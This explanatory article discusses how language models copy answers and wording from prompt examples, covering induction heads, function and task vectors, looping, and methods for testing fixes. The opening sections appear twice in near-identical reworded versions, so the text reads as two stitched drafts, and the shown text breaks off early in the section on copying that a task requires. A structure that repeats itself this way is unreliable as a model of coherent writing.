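# Reducing unwanted copying of prompt examples by language models

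## How a model comes to copy its examples

A large language model can often perform an unfamiliar task when its prompt, the text a user supplies, contains a few examples of the task, each an input with a sample output. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model performs a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Giving examples takes little effort, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of its Claude models, recommends it as a reliable way to control format, tone and structure. But the model sometimes repeats an example's answer or wording when it should produce something new.

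In the prompt "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", the numbers count the vowels in each word, so the right continuation is 3. A model that answers "5" has given the answer for "Beautiful". *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2026) uses this prompt to illustrate a copying error, which it defines as a wrong answer that matches one of the answers in the prompt. The definition concerns only the output, so it also covers a model that reaches 5 by miscounting. Ali and colleagues accept that some errors of this form have causes other than copying, such as a wrongly recognised pattern.

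Suppose a charity wants a letter to a donor who gave books, and includes in the prompt a letter it once sent to a donor who paid for a boiler. The draft has the new donor's name at the top, but later repeats a sentence from the sample: "Your kindness will keep our members warm all winter." There is no single right answer to compare the draft with. The fault is verbatim reuse, which means the model copies several tokens in a row (the words and pieces of words it works with) exactly from an example. The charity's name, the layout and the sign-off should all match the sample, so any remedy has to leave that copying alone.

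Much of the research concerns wrong short answers, which are much easier to count than borrowed sentences. *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?* (2024), a study of chatbots that play an assigned persona, does record models copying whole replies. The researchers filled prompts with examples in which the conversation so far was identical to the one the model had to continue. Annotators had written only five replies per conversation, so a prompt with more than five examples repeated some of them. As the number of examples grew, the model's replies moved closer to the human ones until they were complete copies. This is a harsher test than one sample letter, because the same input and reply appeared together several times. The Prompt Index's *Mastering GPT-4.1*, a third-party summary of prompting advice for an OpenAI model, lists overuse of sample phrases as a common pitfall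 but gives no measurements.

### The induction circuit

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most current models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. A transformer holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token in the text, and each layer adds to that vector.

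Attention heads and feed-forward neurons both add to the vector at each position. An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query for the current position and a key for every position up to that point. The better a key fits the query, the more weight the head gives to that position, and the weights sum to one. The head then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. A feed-forward neuron works within a single position. It responds to some pattern in the vector there and adds its own vector in proportion to the response. Researchers have linked some neurons to copying, but the clearest account involves attention heads.

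In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain how a model comes to copy from its prompt, building on the group's earlier work at Anthropic. In their example, the model is given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and continues with "sat".

Copying begins in an early layer with a previous-token head. At each position, this head attends to the previous token and adds information about it to the current position's vector. In the phrase "cat sat", the vector at "sat" therefore contains information about both "cat" and "sat".

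In a later layer, at the second "cat", another head called the induction head forms a query that matches any position whose record of the previous token is "cat". The first "sat" is such a position, so the attention weight goes there rather than to the earlier "cat". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the link between the two heads K-composition, because the early head's output enters the later head through its keys. The link also explains why Olsson and colleagues find induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but never in those with one, since an earlier layer has to write the record before the induction head can match against it.

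The induction head then copies the identity of the matched token to the current position, and its output raises the logit of "sat". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that these two kinds of head are enough to produce this behaviour in a small two-layer model. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, but the principle is the same.

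The procedure works the same way for any tokens, and each copied token sets up the next copy. Once "sat" is added to the text, it becomes the current token. Earlier, "on" followed "sat", so the circuit raises the logit of "on", then of "the", then of "mat". This is why induction heads tend to repeat whole sequences. In the charity's letter, the words "Your kindness" in the draft may be enough to make the rest of the old sentence more likely, token by token.

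In the vowel prompt the current token is the arrow, which has appeared twice before, once with 2 after it and once with 5. A head that follows the rule strictly will raise the logits of both numbers, regardless of how many vowels the new word has. Olsson and colleagues also suspect that large models contain looser versions of the circuit, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Such a circuit amounts to a nearest-neighbour method. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) notes that a model can solve some in-context tasks this way, by finding the example whose input most resembles the question and guessing the same answer. That guess is sensible when sorting film reviews into good and bad, so the copying can look like learning. The same copying can look like a fault when counting vowels, where the guess is close to useless because two words can be very similar in meaning and have quite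 different numbers of vowels.

### Finding the heads that copy

To find induction heads, researchers run a model on random tokens, where neither grammar nor knowledge of the world helps with prediction. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use a sequence of *s* random tokens followed by the first *s* − 1 of them again. For head *h* in layer *l* they compute the prefix-matching score:

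$$\text{PrefixMatching}(l,h)=\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1}A^{(l,h)}_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

Here *A* with the subscripts *s* + *i* and *i* + 1 is the weight that the head gives to position *i* + 1 when the current position is *s* + *i*. The second copy of token *i* is at position *s* + *i*, and the token that followed the first copy is at position *i* + 1. The score is therefore the average weight that the head gives to the token it would have to copy.

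If *s* = 4 and the tokens are "fig, blue, seven, run, fig, blue, seven", the score averages the weight from the second "fig" to the first "blue", from the second "blue" to the first "seven", and from the second "seven" to "run". If those weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

No natural threshold separates induction heads from other heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts every head that scores above 0.3 and finds 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) instead takes the top 2% of heads in each model. The two criteria can select different heads, which matters for any proposal to switch off "the induction heads".

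The score also covers only half of the definition. Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to attend to the right token on repeated random text and to raise that token's logit. A head could attend to the right token without raising its logit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces a model's components back to the training data that shaped them, tested a probe based on the matching alone. This probe was worse than one covering the whole head at identifying the training examples that promote induction.

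### Is copying what makes examples work?

In-context learning involves more than copying, so it may be possible to remove copying without losing the rest. Copying can solve a task only when the answer is in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues call such tasks extractive, and call tasks whose answer is not in the prompt abstractive. After "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:" the answer is "pen", which the model can copy from the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" the answer is "Cairo", which the prompt does not contain. The vowel prompt is also abstractive. A letter combines the two kinds of task, since the name of the charity comes from the prompt and the sentence about the books has to be new.

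In 2022 the case for induction heads as the main cause of in-context learning looked fairly good. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and carried out more than 50,000 ablations, each removing the contribution of a single head. Early in training they saw a short phase in which induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. When they altered the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. When they ablated the heads in small models, much of the improvement disappeared. They noted that their evidence was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

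Their result depends heavily on how they measured in-context learning. Their score compares the model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th, to measure how much the extra context helps. They chose it because it did not depend on a selection of tasks. But ordinary text often repeats itself, so a model that simply reuses earlier phrases will score well without having learned any task from examples. Later work has weakened the evidence for the link. Yin and Steinhardt found in 12 models that accuracy on tasks given by examples depends mainly on other heads, and Şahin and colleagues trained models that copy far less and still perform abstractive tasks.

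### The heads that carry the task

The other heads came to light through an experiment on prompts with scrambled answers. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first ran a model on many good prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms, and recorded each attention head's average output. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was, and ran the model again with one head's output replaced by its recorded average. The head's causal effect is the difference this makes to the probability of the right answer *y*:

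effect of head = P(*y*, shuffled prompt with the head's average inserted) − P(*y*, shuffled prompt)

Heads that score highly on this test, called function-vector heads, restore information about the task that the shuffled examples no longer give. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of the ten strongest of its 448 heads into one vector for each task. They added this function vector to the model while it processed a question with no examples. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These results cover only questions that the models could answer with ten examples, so they show roughly how much of the examples' effect the vector reproduces.

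Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) reached a similar result with a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They gave the model its examples followed by a dummy question, such as "Plum →", and took the whole vector at the arrow from an intermediate layer, which is called the task vector. They then inserted it at the same place in a run that contained only the real question. Over 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of their normal accuracy, against 10–20% with neither examples nor vector.

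In an experiment that bears more directly on copying, Hendel and colleagues left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another. When the examples mapped a letter to the next one (a → b) and the vector was for capitalizing letters (a → A), the model gave the capital 77% of the time. At least for these tasks, a model can work from a compressed record of the task and make little use of the examples' text.

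It is less certain how far this goes. The tasks were simple, with single-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues doubt that one vector would be enough for complex tasks. Writing a letter is surely complex in this sense. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors and task vectors carry similar information, but could not get function vectors to work on Gemma 3, a family of Google models.

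### Copying words and copying meanings

Models also copy by two routes. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that copy whole words or names, which they call concept induction heads, alongside the already known heads that copy token by token. A model may split "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is about to recur, a token-level head attends to the next token to be copied, while a concept induction head attends to the word's last token, where transformers tend to gather the meaning of the whole word.

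Translation shows the difference between concept induction heads and function-vector heads. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept induction heads from a prompt that translated the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 then produced the Chinese word for "child", so these heads had set the content. When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt to a German-to-Russian one, the word kept its meaning but the output switched from Russian to English, so these heads had set the task.

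So we can, in principle, stop a model from copying exact wording while it still does the task. Feucht and colleagues saw something similar when they ablated token-level heads and models began to paraphrase sentences they would otherwise have copied. But I would not read this as a solution to the letter problem.

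## How a model comes to copy its examples

A large language model can often perform an unfamiliar task when its prompt, the text a user supplies, contains a few worked examples, each pairing an input with a sample output. This is called in-context learning, in which a model performs a task from examples or instructions in the prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Providing examples takes little effort, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of the company's Claude models, recommends it as a dependable way to control format, tone and structure. But the model sometimes repeats an example's answer or wording when it should produce something new.

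In the prompt "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", the numbers count the vowels in each word, so the right continuation is 3. A model that answers "5" has given the answer for "Beautiful". Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, use this prompt to illustrate a copying error, which they define as a wrong answer that matches one of the answers in the prompt. Because this definition concerns only the output, it would also include a model that reached 5 by miscounting. Ali and colleagues accept that some errors of this form have other causes, such as a wrongly recognised pattern.

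Suppose a charity wants a letter to a donor who gave books, and its prompt includes a letter it once sent to a donor who paid for a boiler. The draft has the new donor's name at the top but also a sentence copied from the sample: "Your kindness will keep our members warm all winter." There is no single right answer to compare the draft with. The fault is verbatim reuse, in which several tokens in a row (the words and pieces of words that a model works with) repeat an example word for word. The charity's name, the layout and the sign-off should still match the sample, so any remedy has to preserve that copying.

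Much of the research concerns wrong short answers, which are much easier to count than borrowed sentences. However, *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?* (2024), a study of chatbots that play an assigned persona, reports a model copying whole replies. The researchers filled prompts with examples that used the same conversation the model had to continue. Annotators had written only five replies per conversation, so prompts with more than five examples repeated some of them. As the number of examples grew, the model's replies moved closer to the human ones until they were complete copies. This is a harsher test than giving the model one sample letter, because the same input and reply appeared several times. The Prompt Index's *Mastering GPT-4.1*, a third-party summary of prompting advice for an OpenAI model, lists overuse of sample phrases as a common pitfall but gives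 no measurements.

### The induction circuit

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most current models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. A transformer holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token in the text, and each layer adds another vector to it.

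Attention heads and feed-forward neurons both add to the vector at each position in the text. An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query for the current position and a key for every position up to and including that one. The better a key fits the query, the more weight the head gives to that position, and the weights sum to one. The head then adds a weighted mixture of information from these positions to the current position's vector. A feed-forward neuron works within a single position. It responds to a pattern in the vector there and adds its own vector in proportion to the strength of the response. Researchers have tied some neurons to copying, but the clearest account of copying concerns attention heads.

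Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) give that account in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, building on the group's earlier work at Anthropic. They illustrate it by explaining why a model continues the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat".

The process begins in an early layer with a previous-token head. At each position, this head attends to the token just before and adds information about it to the current position's vector. In "cat sat", the vector at "sat" therefore contains information about both "cat" and "sat".

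The match happens in a later layer, at the second "cat", where another head, the induction head, forms a query that fits any position whose record of the previous token is "cat". The first "sat" is such a position, so the head attends to it rather than to the earlier "cat". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term K-composition for the link between the two heads, because the early head's output enters the later head through its keys. Because the record must exist before the induction head can use it, Olsson and colleagues find induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but never in those with one.

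The induction head then copies the identity of the matched token to the current position, and its output raises the logit of "sat". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that these two kinds of head are enough to produce this behaviour in a small two-layer model. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, but the principle is the same.

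The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, and each token it copies can trigger the next. Once "sat" has been added to the text, it becomes the current token. The token after the earlier "sat" was "on", so the circuit raises the logit of "on", then of "the", then of "mat". Olsson and colleagues point out that induction heads will therefore tend to repeat whole sequences. In the charity's letter, the words "Your kindness" in the draft may be enough to make the rest of the old sentence more probable, token by token.

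In the vowel prompt the current token is the arrow, which has appeared twice before, once with 2 after it and once with 5. A head that follows the rule strictly will raise the logits of both numbers, regardless of how many vowels the new word has. Olsson and colleagues also suspect that large models contain looser versions of the circuit, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Such a circuit amounts to a nearest-neighbour method. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) notes that one can in principle solve some in-context tasks this way, by finding the example whose input most resembles the question and guessing the same answer. This is sensible for sorting film reviews into good and bad, but close to useless for counting vowels, because two words can be very similar in meaning and have quite different numbers of vowels.

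### Finding the heads that copy

To find induction heads, researchers run a model on random tokens, where neither grammar nor knowledge of the world helps with prediction. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use a sequence of *s* random tokens followed by the first *s* − 1 of them again. For head *h* in layer *l* they compute the prefix-matching score:

$$\text{PrefixMatching}(l,h)=\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1}A^{(l,h)}_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

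Here *A* with subscripts *s* + *i* and *i* + 1 is the weight the head gives to position *i* + 1 when the current position is *s* + *i*. The second copy of token *i* is at position *s* + *i*, and position *i* + 1 holds the token that followed its first copy. The score is therefore the average weight the head gives to the token it would have to copy.

If *s* = 4 and the tokens are "fig, blue, seven, run, fig, blue, seven", the score averages the weights from the second "fig" to the first "blue", from the second "blue" to the first "seven", and from the second "seven" to "run". If those weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

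There is no natural line between induction heads and other attention heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts every head that scores above 0.3 as an induction head, and finds 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) instead takes the top 2% of heads in each model. The two criteria can select different heads, so the choice matters when somebody proposes to switch off "the induction heads".

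The score also covers only half of the definition of an induction head. Olsson and colleagues require the head both to attend to the right token on repeated random text and to raise that token's logit. A head could attend to the right token without raising its logit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces the components of a model back to the training data that shaped them, found that a probe using only the head's matching was worse at identifying the training examples that promote induction than a probe covering the whole head.

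### Is copying what makes examples work?

Copying can be removed without losing in-context learning only if in-context learning involves more than copying. Şahin and colleagues call a task extractive if its answer is in the prompt and abstractive if it is not. Copying can solve only extractive tasks. After "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the model can copy the answer, "pen", from the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it can't copy the answer, "Cairo", because the prompt doesn't contain it. The vowel prompt is also abstractive. A letter combines the two, because the name of the charity comes from the prompt but the sentence about the books has to be new.

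In 2022 the evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning looked fairly good. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and carried out more than 50,000 ablations, each removing an attention head's contribution. Early in training they saw a short phase in which induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. When they altered the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. When they ablated the heads in small models, much of the improvement disappeared. They described the evidence as causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

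This finding depends heavily on how they measured in-context learning. Their score compares the model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th, so it captures how much the extra context helps. They chose it because it did not depend on a selection of tasks. But ordinary text often repeats itself, and a model that reuses earlier phrases will do well on this measure without having learned any task from examples. Later work has weakened the link between copying heads and in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt found in 12 models that accuracy on tasks with worked examples depends mainly on other heads, and Şahin and colleagues trained models that copy far less and still perform abstractive tasks.

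### The heads that carry the task

Those other heads came to light through an experiment on prompts with scrambled answers. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first ran a model on many good prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms, and recorded each attention head's average output. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was. They ran the model again and substituted the recorded average for the output of a single head. The head's causal effect is the difference this makes to the probability of the right answer *y*:

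effect of head = P(*y*, shuffled prompt with the head's average inserted) − P(*y*, shuffled prompt)

Heads with a large effect, called function-vector heads, restore information about the task that the shuffled examples no longer give. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of the ten strongest of its 448 heads into one vector for each task. They added this function vector to the model while it processed a question with no examples. Accuracy across six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples, so they show roughly how much of the examples' effect the vector reproduces.

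Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result with a simpler method. They gave the model its examples followed by a dummy question, such as "Plum →", and recorded the whole activation vector at the arrow in an intermediate layer. They then inserted this "task vector" at the same position and layer in a run that contained only the real question. Over 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of their normal accuracy, compared with 10–20% with neither examples nor vector.

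In an experiment more directly relevant to copying, Hendel and colleagues left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another. When the examples mapped a letter to the next one (a → b) and the vector was for capital letters (a → A), the model gave the capital 77% of the time. At least for these tasks, a model can work from a compressed record of the task and make little use of the examples' text.

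It is less certain how far this goes, because the tasks were simple, with single-token answers. Hendel and colleagues allow that complex tasks may need more than one vector, and writing a letter is surely complex in this sense. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that function vectors and task vectors carry similar information, but reports no success with function vectors on Gemma 3, a family of Google models.

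### Copying words and copying meanings

Models copy text by two routes. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that alongside the familiar heads that copy token by token, there are "concept induction heads" that copy whole words or names. A model may break "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is about to recur, a token-level head attends to "w", the next piece to copy, while a concept induction head attends to "wing", the last piece, where transformers tend to gather the meaning of the whole word.

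In translation experiments, Feucht and colleagues found that concept induction heads set the content of the output and function-vector heads set the task. They took the outputs of concept induction heads from a prompt that translated the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian.

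So it is possible in principle to suppress the copying of exact wording while the model still does the task. Feucht and colleagues saw something like this when they ablated token-level heads and models began to paraphrase sentences they would otherwise have copied. This would only partly solve the charity's problem, because a model that copies meaning without wording could still thank the new donor for a boiler. The distinction hardly applies to the vowel prompt, since "5" is a single token and either route might supply it.

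Induction heads and function-vector heads are also not fully distinct. In the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt examined, function-vector heads typically scored at around the 90th to 95th percentile of all heads for induction, although seven of the models had no head in the top 2% for both, and the overlap in the rest was 5–15%. Todd and colleagues found that function-vector heads give most of their attention weight to the answers in the examples, as a copying head would. Turning heads down based on their induction score alone therefore risks turning down some that carry information about the task.

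### Copying from the prompt and looping

Language models can also fall into loops when generating long text, producing the same phrase or sentence over and over. In a loop, the model repeats its own output, which can happen even when the prompt contains no examples. Many remedies for repetition come from work on loops, so it matters whether looping and copying prompt examples have the same cause.

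Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared loops that models fall into on their own with repetition that a prompt sets up, using three Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had the models continue them, always taking the most probable token. The output repeated itself in 82% of cases. They then made a second prompt from each looping passage by writing the passage twice. Both prompts led to the same repeated text, so a difference inside the model could not come from a difference in its output.

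After natural text, the looping tokens had high probability from the start, whereas after the doubled passage their probability began low and climbed steeply. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two heads promoted repetition in both conditions. In natural loops, they became fully active only at the second cycle, once the text contained enough repetition to copy. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a loop, once started, triggers the same copying behaviour as a repetitive prompt. Other heads were active in only one condition. Many heads contributed slightly to natural loops, while after the doubled passage some heads counteracted the repetition, more strongly with each cycle.

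This is good evidence that repetition has more than one mechanism, but neither condition quite matches the case of the charity's letter. Showing a passage twice encourages the model to produce it a third time, whereas a new question after an example calls for something different. Mahaut and Franzon also estimated each head's contribution from its output and did not ablate the heads in this comparison, so their evidence for separate causes is weaker than an ablation would provide.

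Remedies that act on induction heads seem most likely to carry over from loops to examples, because these shared heads respond to repetition in the context whatever its source. Remedies that depend on repetition building up are less likely to carry over. A loop grows more probable with each cycle, so a detector has many chances to catch it, while a sentence from a sample letter may appear only once in the draft. A penalty that counts only generated tokens will miss that sentence because the first copy is in the prompt. Remedies that act on neurons that become active only after the output has begun to repeat may also miss it. A fix for loops can be blunt because hardly anyone wants a loop, but a fix for copying from examples must still let the model get the charity's name right.

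## Testing whether copying is the fault and whether a fix does harm

It helps to check whether copying is causing the errors before choosing a fix, and to check afterwards whether the fix has made anything else worse. Both checks can use the same four sets of prompts, run before and after the change with identical sampling settings.

| Prompt set | Example | What to count | Result of a good fix |
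|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted copying | A letter about donated books, with the boiler letter as the example | Sentences or wrong answers taken from an example | Falls |
| Needed copying | The charity's name and sign-off, or a clause quoted from a contract | Exact matches | No change |
| Abstractive tasks | The capital of Egypt, after examples for Greece and China | Right answers | No change, or a rise |
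| Ordinary work without examples | A summary, a sum or a story | The usual measures of quality | No change |

A fix that changes the model's weights or switches off attention heads affects every prompt, including those with nothing to copy, so it needs testing on all four sets. Rewriting an example affects only the prompts that contain it, so it doesn't need testing on the last set.

### How many errors would match by chance?

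Ali and colleagues also write their definition of a copying error formally. In a prompt with *n* examples, let *S* be the set of example answers, *y*\* the right answer to the new question and *ŷ* the model's answer. The model makes a copying error when

*ŷ* ≠ *y*\* and *ŷ* ∈ *S*.

In the vowel prompt, *S* is {2, 5} and *y*\* is 3. A model that ignored the examples would still sometimes answer 2 or 5, and the definition would count those answers as copying errors.

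We can estimate how often a wrong answer would match an example answer by chance. Ali and colleagues used words with one to eight vowels, and in their two-example prompts they chose example answers that differed from each other and from the right answer. That leaves seven possible wrong answers, *n* of which appear in the examples. If the model picks a wrong answer uniformly at random, the chance of a match is *n*/7, or *n*/(*K* − 1) with *K* possible answers.

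The table sets these chance rates beside the shares that Ali and colleagues report for Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta.

| Examples in prompt | Copying share expected by chance | Reported copying share | Share left after allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 = 0.143 | 0.835 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2/7 = 0.286 | 0.500 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 3/7 = 0.429 | 0.691 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 4/7 = 0.571 | 0.792 | 0.51 |

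The last column estimates *c*, the fraction of errors that are real copies, assuming that the rest are uniform random mistakes. The reported share is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*n*/7, which we can solve for *c*. With four examples, random mistakes alone would give a share of 0.571, so on this rough model the reported share of 0.792 means that copying accounts for only about half of the errors.

The gap is smaller for some other models. The reported share for OPT 1.3B with two examples is 0.378, which leaves only about 13% of errors that copying could explain. All these shares come from a single run, so small differences between models mean little.

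The high share with one example is also ambiguous. "Dolphin → 2" gives the model little information about the task, since the 2 could be a category or a rating. If the model has not identified the task, repeating the 2 may be a sensible guess.

The calculation depends heavily on the uniformity assumption, which is probably wrong. A model that miscounts vowels is more likely to be out by one than by five. Suppose its wrong answers for "Octopus" are split equally between 2 and 4. Half of its errors will then match the answer for "Dolphin" without any copying, which is exactly the share reported for Llama 3 8B with two examples. Other departures from the assumptions lower the chance rate. If two examples share an answer, or if the right answer is among the examples, fewer of the possible wrong answers can match.

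A better baseline uses the model's mistakes. The tester collects its wrong answers to questions with the same right answer, then scores each one against the examples from a different prompt. The match rate measures how often the model's typical mistakes coincide with example answers that were not in its prompt. Changing an example and asking again is an even more direct test. If the model answers 5 for "Octopus", the tester can replace "Beautiful → 5" with "Avocado → 4". If the wrong answer then changes from 5 to 4, that is good evidence of copying.

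The share of errors that are copies can also be misleading as a measure of a fix. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 of them copies. A fix that leaves those 50 and adds 50 errors of other kinds will cut the share from 50% to 33%. It is safer to report copying errors as a proportion of all prompts, alongside accuracy.

The share of errors that match an example also varies considerably between tasks. Ali and colleagues argue that copying errors occur at similar rates across tasks, but when Llama 3 8B counted the objects mentioned in a sentence, only 10–24% of its errors matched an example, far below its shares for vowel counting. A figure from one task is therefore a poor guide to another.

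Verbatim reuse needs a different count, because a letter has no fixed list of possible answers. Eisenstadt, Cohen and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *To Copy or Not to Copy*. Some software speeds up text generation by copying several tokens from earlier text as a guess at what comes next, then having the model check the guess. This wastes time when the overlap with the earlier text is accidental, as when a variable name recurs in a proof. Accidental overlaps trigger more than half of all copying attempts in tasks with a lot of reasoning. Eisenstadt and colleagues therefore labeled a token as copied in their training data only if it belonged to a run of at least five tokens that had appeared earlier.

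A match of five tokens is a reasonable starting threshold for the charity's letter, after setting aside the name, the layout and the sign-off. However, "Thank you so much for" would still count as a match, and most thank-you letters contain something like it. Comparing the draft with old letters that were not in the prompt shows how often stock phrases match by chance. If the model is copying from the boiler letter, the draft's overlap with that letter should be well above that rate.

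### When the right answer is among the examples

Copying can produce right answers as well as wrong ones. When a task has only a few possible answers, the right one often appears in the examples by accident. A film-review prompt with five examples, for instance, will usually include both "positive" and "negative", so a model that copies one has a fair chance of being right. Şahin and colleagues noticed that this affects many tasks that are supposed to be abstractive.

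They therefore ran a target-excluded test, in which no example has the same answer as the question. An ordinary model with a billion parameters averaged 20.6% over 34 tasks with the usual examples and 15.1% with the target excluded. On the three tasks that involved whole sentences, its score fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. Most of its apparent skill there seems to have depended on having the answer in the prompt.

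For the same reason, accuracy on an ordinary test can fall after a good fix. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the right answer is among the examples for 50 of them. On those 50, the model gets 15 right by doing the task and another 15 by copying an answer that happens to be right. On the other 50, it gets 15 right, all by doing the task. Its score is 45%. Suppose a fix then stops the copying entirely, and the model gets 18 right in each half because copying no longer interferes with the task. The score falls to 36%, although the model has become better at the task. The improvement is visible in the target-excluded half, where the number of right answers rises from 15 to 18.

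Target exclusion also introduces a bias, because the right answer is never among the example answers. A fix that only pushed the model away from every example answer would score well. With eight possible answers and four of them in the examples, blind guessing is right one time in eight, while guessing only among the other four is right one time in four. The models that Şahin and colleagues trained to copy less scored higher when the target was excluded than when it was not, which is consistent with some avoidance of this kind.

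The test works especially badly when there are only two possible answers. To test a positive film review, every example in the prompt would need the answer "negative", and the model might reasonably infer that no other answer was allowed.

It therefore makes sense to report accuracy separately for an ordinary mix of prompts, prompts that exclude the right answer, and prompts that include it among several others. A fix that teaches the model to avoid copying will do well on the second set and badly on the third, while one that makes the model attend to the task should do well on both.

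### Comparing the fix with a random change

Almost any change to a model will affect what it copies. To show that a fix works because it targets copying, the tester needs to compare it with a matched control, a random change of the same kind and size.

Ali and colleagues compared their method, which removes neurons that appear to promote copying, with removing the same percentage of neurons at random. They tested the small version of GPT-2 on capitalizing letters after a single example. Removing the chosen neurons raised its accuracy from 24% to 53%, but removing random ones also raised it to 34%, so about a third of the gain might have come from removing neurons of any sort. The result was clearer for OPT 350M on an antonym task with two examples, where accuracy rose from 32% to 38% after removing the chosen neurons and fell to 30% after removing random ones.

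If a fix switches off 20 attention heads with high prefix-matching scores, the control should switch off 20 others chosen at random from the same layers, since a head's layer can affect how much damage its removal does. One random set may include an important head by chance, so the tester should try several.

Even then, the comparison is imperfect. Heads that copy may contribute more to every kind of computation than the average head, and some of them carry information about the task. Accuracy could therefore fall further than in the control even if the model didn't need copying.

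Changes to training need a control too. Şahin and colleagues trained a model without rewarding it for predicting tokens that an induction head could have copied, which were nearly a third of the training tokens. Losing that much training might have weakened copying by itself, so they trained a control model without rewarding it for predicting the same number of randomly chosen tokens. After 5,000 training steps, a model trained normally continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, the control 93.5%, and the model not rewarded for copyable tokens 13.3%. The drop was therefore mainly due to which tokens were excluded.

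Some fixes change token scores during generation. DRY, for example, penalises tokens that would extend a repeated span. The control for such a fix is a placebo that penalises random tokens as often and as strongly as the real penalty does. This control matters because changing a single token breaks an exact copy, so random changes break many long copies. If the placebo changes 5% of tokens, a copied sentence of ten tokens will survive intact with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A useless penalty would therefore appear to remove about 40% of copied sentences, and it would spoil names and quotations at the same rate.

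### Copying that the task requires

Two studies from 2026 suggest that even a small disturbance can noticeably impair a language model's ability to copy text exactly.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce long random keys and passages from contracts, scientific articles and code exactly. The contract task was the hardest. Three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters reproduced the text exactly in 5.67%, 16.31% and 19.15% of cases. Three models accessed through their developers' services scored between 33.33% and 56.03%.

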